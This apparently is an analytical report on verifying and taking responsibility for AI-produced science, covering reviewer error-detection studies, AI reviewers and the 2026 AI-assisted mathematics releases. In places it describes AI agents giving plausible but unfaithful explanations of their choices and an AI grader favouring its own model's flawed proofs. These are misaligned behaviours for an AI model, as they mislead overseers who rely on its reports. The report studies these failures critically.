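A mistake that many parts share is often easy to find. Suppose one journal prints rates per minute and the agents read them as rates per second, which spoils 1,000 of the 10,000 rates. A random sample of 30 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the spoiled rates. Once somebody understood the cause, they could find and correct every rate from that journal. If the 1,000 errors had separate causes, a sample would be just as likely to include one, but correcting it would not help with the other 999.

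A shared mistake that affects only a few parts is harder to catch. If it makes 20 rates wrong, a sample of 100 has only an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. Those 20 might all belong to one chain of reactions, and so be used together in the same models.

Checking a sample will not reveal a mistake that the checkers also make. Suppose the agents and Ines's colleagues convert old measurements with the same faulty handbook, much as Lena and Tomas relied on the same logbook. The checkers' sensitivity to this mistake is zero, so they would not find it even if they checked all 10,000 rates. Ines needs evidence that does not come from the handbook, such as new laboratory measurements of a few enzymes.

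Checking the parts that are present also cannot show that others are missing, such as the subgroups left out of the list that Serre received. Checking a sample of individual rates will not show that two correct rates are incompatible in the same model because one applies at 25 degrees and the other at 37. Somebody has to examine a whole model to find such faults.

### How much reviewers notice

Medical journals have tested how well their reviewers catch errors by planting some in papers. Smith (1997) reported in *Peer review* that Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues put eight deliberate errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none.

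A later trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers with nine major errors in each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent. Training some of the reviewers made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors. In a randomised trial, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*) put some reviewers' reputations at stake by asking them to reveal their names to the authors, but this had no important effect on the quality of their reviews.

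If each reviewer finds 30 per cent of the errors, two independent reviewers would together find 51 per cent, and a journal would need nine to find 95 per cent. In practice, extra reviewers would help less, because they would tend to miss the same errors. But these figures probably understate what Ines's colleagues can do. The BMJ's reviewers were reading a whole paper to advise an editor, whereas her colleagues spend half a day repeating the work behind one number.

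There is less evidence about what people miss in AI-written work, because researchers tend to treat the experts' verdicts as the correct answers. For example, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof in the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) leaves out one system that made a great many errors and counts 24 distinct errors in the remaining 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed. A random sample of two of these 16 proofs would have included a flawed one 97.5 per cent of the time. A few checks can therefore show that a process is bad, but it takes thousands to show that one is very good.

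AI systems may help people notice more errors. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges graded AI-written proofs, at first unaided and later with an AI-written summary of each proof. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers also checked whether the judges had begun to agree more with the AI system that wrote the summaries, since a persuasive summary could mislead them.

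### When people cannot keep up

Every paper at the BMJ at least had human readers, but at software companies work can arrive faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored, and each active developer was producing about twice as many as in early 2025.

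Total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Throughout, human reviewers approved about half of the pull requests without commenting.

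People reviewed more pull requests in total than before. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number that received a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99. To compensate, the company expanded automated AI review from 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and the author of an AI-written change was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects. People reverse a change only after they notice a problem, so unnoticed errors do not appear in the figures. The study also covers a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using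 them.

This company's reviewers had ended up checking a sample that nobody designed. If they read whichever changes they had time for, the sample was not random, and if half the approvals were silent, nobody could say how sensitive the reviews were. The rule of three then gives no bound, even if every review finds no problems. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the software company StrongDM goes further, telling its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

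### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 of Ines's rates. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of how much that would help. Its AI checker, which looks for mistakes in published AI papers, found 54 of 90 planted mistakes, or 60 per cent. People examined 316 possible mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 83 per cent.

If 300 of Ines's rates are wrong, a checker with the same sensitivity would find 180 and miss 120. Once her group had corrected the 180, the chance that all 50 rates in a model were right would rise from 22 to 55 per cent. If 83 per cent of the checker's reports were genuine, her colleagues would have to examine about 216 rates rather than all 10,000. They should expect a higher proportion of false alarms, however, because the published papers contained more than four confirmed mistakes each, and a checker has fewer real mistakes to report in cleaner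 work.

AI reviewers also look in places where human reviewers don't. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer had read a paper's code and reported an error that, if real, meant the core data were wrong. The scientist who assessed this report said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find such an error. But the scientists had trouble confirming what the AI reviewers found. One thought a report seemed correct but could not be certain without reading the rest of the code, and another used Claude Code to check.

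Someone has to check an AI judge's error reports, because some are wrong. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts checked all 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs and found that 26 were genuine. In the other three, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and flagged a missing case that the theorem did not require. The experts also checked a random 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classified as taking a different approach from the human proof. Even if all 18 were classified correctly, up to 15 per cent of the 371 could have been misclassified.

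The errors that AI reviewers miss are a bigger problem. Of the proofs that Luna accepted in eight unanimous votes, 7.5 per cent still had substantive errors. At that rate, there is only a 2 per cent chance that 50 such proofs would all be sound. More votes from the same system may not help much, because copies of a model tend to miss the same errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an AI grader, based on OpenAI's model o3, that made more mistakes when grading o3's proofs than when grading other models' proofs. The grader sometimes gave high marks to a proof that had all the expected sections and lemmas even though its central claim was false.

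Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. Teams with the most code to review may have been the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a real benefit.

Lee explains how people can come to rely on a useful checker for things it never tested. Her example is a set of models that predict whether a psychology study will replicate, which were right 65 to 78 per cent of the time. The researchers who built them defined success by the judgement of the teams that repeated the studies, and those teams mostly asked whether the new study alone found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By that definition, 39 per cent of the original studies replicated. But when the old and new data are combined,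 as some epidemiologists recommend for deciding how far to believe a claim, 68 per cent show a significant effect in the original direction. A model trained on the first definition is a poor guide to the second. The researchers nevertheless described their models as predicting "replicability" in general and proposed them as a way to improve confidence in findings.

Lee calls this move "inference by false ascent". People give a narrow measure a broader name, then use it for something else the name seems to cover. Ines could do the same by marking her database "AI-verified" when she had evidence only that the checker catches arithmetic slips. A biologist would reasonably take the label to mean that the agents had also chosen the right measurements. Lee wants scientists to keep such tools but continue questioning what each one is for and how reliable it is for that purpose. Ines could make this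 easier by publishing the checker's sensitivity for each kind of error.

### Have referees always checked selectively?

Defenders of sampling can reply that science has never met the standard in the table above. A referee of a long proof studies the steps that look doubtful and skims the rest. The BMJ's reviewers missed about 70 per cent of major errors, and the twelve referees of Hales's proof gave up before certifying all of it. No journal requires 3,000 clean checks before it publishes human work. If AI agents make no more errors than people, it seems unfair to hold them to a stricter standard.

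But human papers had another safeguard besides the referee. Before submission, somebody had worked out each part, understood it and risked a reputation on it. The author had therefore already examined the parts that the referee skipped, and had a reason to examine them well. The referee's questions also tested the author, not just the paper. If Lena can explain ten of the factors in her calibration table, she can probably explain the eleventh, because she worked it out in the same way. Ines can similarly use her 100 clean rates to estimate how often the agents are right, but she can't infer that anyone can explain the other 9,900.

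Scientific authors have not always been as careful as this reply assumes. Schön's co-authors put their names to measurements they had never seen. In *To Err Is Human*, the AI checker found an average of more than four genuine mistakes in each published, human-written paper, though most were minor. If Ines wants to know only what proportion of the rates are wrong, the defenders are right that she should hold agents and people to the same standard. She could have biochemists work out a few hundred rates, check these and the agents' rates in the same way, and use whichever method produced fewer errors.

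But when a biologist's model fails and she suspects rate 7,312, she needs someone to question about that rate, not just a low error rate. Amina needed the same for her enzyme's pocket. If rate 7,312 was not among the 100 sampled, Ines's group will have to spend the half-day on it that they had saved by sampling.

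## Who answers for a part that no human understands?

A biologist who suspects rate 7,312 could take her question to Ines, who signed the paper, to the company that built the agents, to anyone who certified the database, or to one of the agents. She wants someone to explain the rate and correct it if it is wrong. She would also like whoever answers to have had something to lose, because people who expect to face consequences for mistakes have a reason to be careful.

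### What a signature promises

Most journals would send her to Ines. The ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship and holds people responsible for everything they submit, including AI-generated material. It tells them to review that material carefully because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong. *Nature* and *Science* also refuse to list AI systems as authors, and hold the human authors accountable for the paper. arXiv, the server where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, has told authors since 2023 that they are fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they produced them. Ines must answer for the rate under all these rules, but none explicitly requires her to be able to explain it.

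The programmers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, ask for more. They do not let an AI agent add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code. A person must review the code, add that line and take full responsibility. Under the kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content, contributors should also submit only what they understand and can defend.

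Mathematicians have traditionally been just as strict. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), most of whose nine members are mathematicians, describes a long-standing norm that authors understand a paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group adds that a person can now get an argument by prompting an AI system without being able to understand it, verify it or take full responsibility for it.

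Editors can easily ask whether someone used AI, but the answer reveals little about whether that person understands the work. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives an example from the machine-learning conference ICML. In 2026 its organisers forbade some reviewers to use language models, used hidden prompts to detect those who did, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. The prompts could show that a reviewer had used a model, but not whether the reviewer agreed with the model's criticisms and could defend them. Ye calls the deeper problem "unowned judgment", a claim or decision shaped by AI that no accountable person or institution will stand behind.

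Even very open disclosure doesn't show whether authors understand their work. Heidari and Mohseni report that Claude drafted their sections on AI as a member of the scientific community and on verified and understood findings, working from arguments and an outline they supplied. A reader would have to question Heidari and Mohseni to learn whether they understand those sections. They propose the same test for everyone else, because they care less about who used AI than about who can defend the work unaided.

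### Taking the blame for a machine

A signature from someone who doesn't understand the work can do harm if it only gives people someone to blame. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this situation a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

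One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame.

Authors usually have more control than those operators, because they can take months to check a result and can choose not to publish it. Levent Alpöge, who announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had that choice. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports his admission that he had yet to master Claude's share of the proof. He put his reputation behind the announcement and referred doubters to the Lean code. His signature is not a moral crumple zone, because he would deserve some of the embarrassment if the proof failed.

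An invented analyst called Farid is in a worse position. His employer requires him to approve 200 AI-made analyses a week, which leaves 12 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. One of them contains an error that would have taken half a day to find. Because Farid signed it, his employer can dismiss him, but he could not have caught the error in the time he had and cannot change the quota. If only he is blamed, the employer has little reason to lower it.

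Ines falls between these two cases. She chose to publish 10,000 rates after checking 100. If her paper explains how she sampled them, she can fairly be held responsible for that account and for the decision to publish. But if the journal holds her responsible for each rate as though she had worked it out herself, the biologist has someone to blame but still no explanation. Making signers responsible works best when they can respond by checking more or publishing less.

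### What a company can answer for

The company that built the model has more power to put things right. It has the records of what the model did, can run the model again, and can withdraw a bad result. But it may not be able to explain the result. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September 2026) that its model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians. Koskinen denies that developers can take informed responsibility for an opaque system's conclusions.

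OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the nine members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public. They have no power over OpenAI's decisions, and they say the company remains responsible for them.

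The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations of 29 September, it first asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the group's concern that such testing could create a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else.

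For results that companies have already produced, the group recommends that a mathematician who fully understands the paper post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. If nobody understands it, the company should use its models to make the paper as readable as possible, credit earlier work, and formalise the proof as far as possible. It should then help to pay for people to work out what the proof means. Existing non-profit institutions should decide which of these efforts to fund, and mathematicians should lead them.

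This form of accountability is unusual because the company would have to support the people who might one day explain a lemma, rather than explain it itself. It would also pay even when the proof was right, whereas penalties for mistakes apply only when somebody finds a mistake.

OpenAI followed some of this advice when it released 722 manuscripts a week later. The comparison below draws on the company's own account and on IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*:

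| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Released results from such a model |
| Publish the model's name and the prompts | Published neither |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning and the cost of computing | Published summaries of some of the reasoning, and estimates of the computing used |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted, about 4,000 in all |
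| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean code for the main result of about 42 per cent of the manuscripts |
| Support work on human understanding | Promised to pay for workshops and conferences |

The number of problems attempted helps readers judge the papers that have no Lean code. Suppose the model writes a convincing but wrong proof for one problem in 100. If it tries 4,000 problems, it will produce about 40 wrong proofs. If all of these are among the 372 problems in the release, 11 per cent of the released solutions will be wrong. If it had tried only 400 problems, about four, or 1 per cent, would be wrong. AGMAI has not endorsed the findings, so readers cannot treat its involvement as a guarantee that they are correct.

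The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, did not want to be involved in the release. In its statement, AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI published the output of an unreleased model. But the company had said that the model had solved more than 100 open problems before AGMAI made its request, and AGMAI also wanted companies to release significant results as soon as possible. Keeping the proofs secret would not have undone that testing, though OpenAI could have published the prompts.

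### Certifying a proof and awarding a prize

Certifiers can answer precisely, but only about what they certified. The two Lean organisations can explain why they accept Alpöge's proof by describing the formal statement, the checkers and the steps they took. If someone found a fault in that process, the organisations could withdraw the certificate and would lose some of the trust their work depends on. But they have no special ability to explain a lemma in the middle of 17 million lines of code.

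The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but named no winner. It expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It accepts that computers and formal proof were far less developed when it devised the rules, but maintains that the rules' principles are still valid. These concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

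The existing rules require a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge has so far released a short statement and code, so he would have to wait even if nobody doubted the proof. The institute is asking for more than the Lean organisations certified, and more certificates would not meet those additional requirements.

Understanding came before certification for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which the institute has awarded the prize. Grigori Perelman understood the proof he posted in 2002 and 2003, but it was so terse that other mathematicians spent years writing out the details before they were sure of it. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, which he declined. The order is reversed for the Riemann hypothesis, where certification took a day but understanding may take years.

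The institute may also have to decide whose understanding counts. Suppose that in 2029 a mathematician, Yuki, publishes a readable proof based on Alpöge's code. Alpöge and Claude would have found the proof, but Yuki would have supplied what the institute says it is waiting for. If only the first discoverer can win, the prize gives Yuki no reason to spend three years on the explanation. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *OpenAI formează un grup consultativ pentru matematică*.

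### Asking the AI system

An AI system might seem to be the best candidate to answer for a part that no human understands. It can answer questions at any hour, and it will not lose interest in the subject as Mason did in the quasithin groups. If the biologist asks the agent about rate 7,312, it may be able to name the papers it used, justify its choice of measurement and recalculate the rate in a minute.

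Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that AI systems could count as members of the scientific community, so that their understanding would be part of the community's. They reply that membership would not solve the problem, because science serves human ends and understanding serves those ends only when people have it. If an AI system understood the world and no human did, people might control nature without being able to question or correct what they were doing. The community also has to pass its understanding on to new members, which it cannot do with understanding that stays inside an AI system.

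Heidari and Mohseni treat responsibility as a separate question. Scientific communities decide whom to admit and whom to hold responsible, and both decisions have changed before. Current AI systems do not answer to professional norms, cannot be punished as members are, and stake no reputation on their claims. Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would be hard to deny future systems the standing of responsible members if those systems could take part in the practices through which scientists answer for their work. Their main argument does not depend on denying AI systems that standing.

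The best case against them starts from what the biologist needs, which is a correct rate, a good explanation and a quick repair. Punishment is useful to her only because it makes contributors careful, and Hardwig thought it did this badly, since science exposes too few cheats. If developers could train an AI system to be careful and show by testing that they had succeeded, it would not matter that the system had no career to lose. The argument that science aims at human understanding would not persuade her either, if all she wanted was a working model of a cell. By this standard, an agent that answered every question well would be a better member of the community than an author who didn't answer her emails.

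This argument is strong on carefulness, but it assumes that the agent's answers are good. An agent can give a plausible reason for choosing a measurement even if something else led to the choice. People do this too, but a scientist whose explanations keep failing gets a reputation that colleagues can take into account. The developer may replace the agent with a new version before the biologist complains, and then nobody can question the system that made the choice. If she asks another copy for a second opinion, it may make the same mistake.

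She therefore needs to check the answer against something else, and doing so may help her understand the part herself. Suppose a mathematician asks Claude why one of Alpöge's lemmas holds. Claude divides the argument into ten short steps, Lean checks them, and she studies them until she can explain the lemma to a colleague and say when it would fail. She can then answer for the lemma. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome this, because they accept that AI can help people gain real understanding. An AI system that answers questions at any hour may be more useful as a teacher than as the accountable party.

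### Four proposals

If no candidate can meet all three conditions for a part today, people can put off using it or replace the rule with something weaker. Heidari and Mohseni would let people use it once it has passed the field's accepted checks. They propose four rules for such findings, which are verified but not yet understood:

- **Labelling.** A paper that reports an AI-made result states whether any human can explain why it holds.
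- **Dependence.** A paper that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for work that explains such results, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** Researchers first explain the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that bear on what people should pursue.

Scientists rely on labels because other scientists can test them. Outside a classroom, nobody can observe whether an author formed her own interpretation before she asked an AI system. But if she claims to understand a proof, anyone can ask her about it after a talk.

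Another proposal is to name a person for each AI contribution. In the simplest version, that person confirms that somebody has done suitable checks, and answers for them. Ye goes further and wants institutions to identify the most important judgements. For each one, somebody would have to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. In Ines's database, choosing between conflicting measurements would be such a judgement, but converting minutes to seconds would not.

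Before the autumn's results, mathematicians had set out a position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2 June 2026). It states that responsibility for correctness remains "exclusively with the human authors", even when they used automated techniques. It also calls for authors to disclose such tools and rejects giving credit to automated systems. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

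The declaration is much firmer about responsibility than about understanding. It describes proof as valuable partly because it shows why a result is true, and suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. But it lists this as one possible standard, alongside formal verification and outside review. Alpöge could accept responsibility for every line of his proof and point to the Lean check, yet still be unable to explain most of the argument.

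The last proposal is to reward explanation. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October. They want universities to change what they reward, make room for explanatory work in publications, and credit participants in large shared projects. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) thinks that over the past century his colleagues came to attach more prestige to solving a problem than to understanding the solution. If AI systems can do the solving, more of that prestige should go to understanding.

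The proposals preserve different conditions of the rule:

| Proposal | Someone understands the part | Someone vouches for it | That person is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and the four rules | Later, if people do the work | Yes, that it passed accepted checks | Yes, for the label and the conclusions |
| A named person who confirms the checks | No, only the checks | Yes | Yes, for the checks |
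| Ye's named judgements | Yes, for the judgements selected | Yes | Yes, including for corrections |
| Leiden Declaration | Encouraged | Yes | Yes, the human authors alone |
| Paying and crediting explanation | Later | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Several of these can be used together. For example, a journal could label a proof as verified, name the person who compared its formal statement with the claim, and publish someone else's explanation of the proof two years later.

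### One paper and two borrowed results

Suppose a number theorist called Marta writes a paper on counting prime numbers. Her first theorem uses the Riemann hypothesis, which, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, limits how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a standard estimate. Lowell Schoenfeld made this precise in 1976. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by less than

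√*x* ln *x* / (8π)

for every *x* from 2,657 upwards. For *x* = 10⁴⁰, the estimate is about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes, and the error is less than 3.7 × 10²⁰, or about three parts in a billion billion.

Suppose Marta's second theorem uses a lemma from the middle of Alpöge's code. She can read its formal statement, but no one can say why it holds.

Under the dependence rule, she would write that her first theorem relies on the Riemann hypothesis, which software has verified and people understand only in outline. This would hardly change her habits, because number theorists have long marked such theorems with the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis". Her second theorem would need a new kind of warning, that it depends on a lemma nobody can explain. If five papers use the theorem, five more use each of those, and another five use each of those in turn, 155 papers will depend on the lemma, and without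 labels most of their authors would not know it.

Marta also names a colleague, Oskar, who compared the lemma's formal statement with the way she uses it. Under the Leiden Declaration, she remains responsible for the paper's correctness as its author. If her journal also required a human description of every central argument, she could supply one for the first theorem, citing the hypothesis as she always has. Her description of the second would have a gap at the lemma, and the editor would have to decide whether the lemma was central enough to delay the paper.

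In 2028 a reader finds a mistake. The lemma's formal statement contains a division, and in one case the divisor is zero. Lean defines the result of dividing by zero as zero, so the statement is true in that case, but it does not mean what Marta needed it to mean. Oskar can explain what he missed and correct the statement. An AI system can try to prove the corrected version, and Lean can check the proof. The labels let the researchers who wrote the 155 later papers find out that they are affected. The proposals would therefore help people trace and repair the mistake, but somebody who understood the lemma might have warned Marta about that case before she published.

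### Costs

If mathematicians insisted on understanding first, Marta would have to hold back both theorems, perhaps for years. In medicine, if an AI-discovered drug had passed its clinical trials and would save 2,000 lives a year, waiting four years for an explanation of how it works would lead to 8,000 deaths. Heidari and Mohseni would avoid these deaths by letting doctors use the drug while researchers study it, as doctors did with anaesthesia.

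In an emergency, they would also let people skip understanding during the research itself. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to agree through a democratic process, and researchers would have to disclose the decision and give the results priority for later study. This process could also be slow. If it took three months and the research led to the same drug, 500 people would die because of the delay.

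Explaining results also takes people away from other work, as Heidari and Mohseni concede. If a mathematician needs three months to understand and write up each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, the job would take one person 93 years, or a team of 20 nearly five years. The priority rule makes this more manageable. If other research depends heavily on only 40 of the results, explaining those would take one person ten years. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit expect their own proposals to add to the burden on university staff, at least for a time.

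Honest labels may also hurt the people who write them. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might take it for laziness. Marta would have a similar reason to leave out the warning about her second theorem if hiring committees counted it against her. Heidari and Mohseni answer that questions can expose a false claim to understand, but this works only if somebody asks those questions. Ye proposes letting people disclose AI assistance without automatically losing credit for their work.

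Finally, a label can make it easier to leave a result unexplained. Heidari and Mohseni set no deadline for explaining a labelled result, and they let each field decide how large a gap between verified and understood findings it will accept. The quasithin gap lasted 23 years even though the specialists thought they needed a proof. Mathematicians who can easily use a properly labelled lemma may feel less pressure to find out why it is true.
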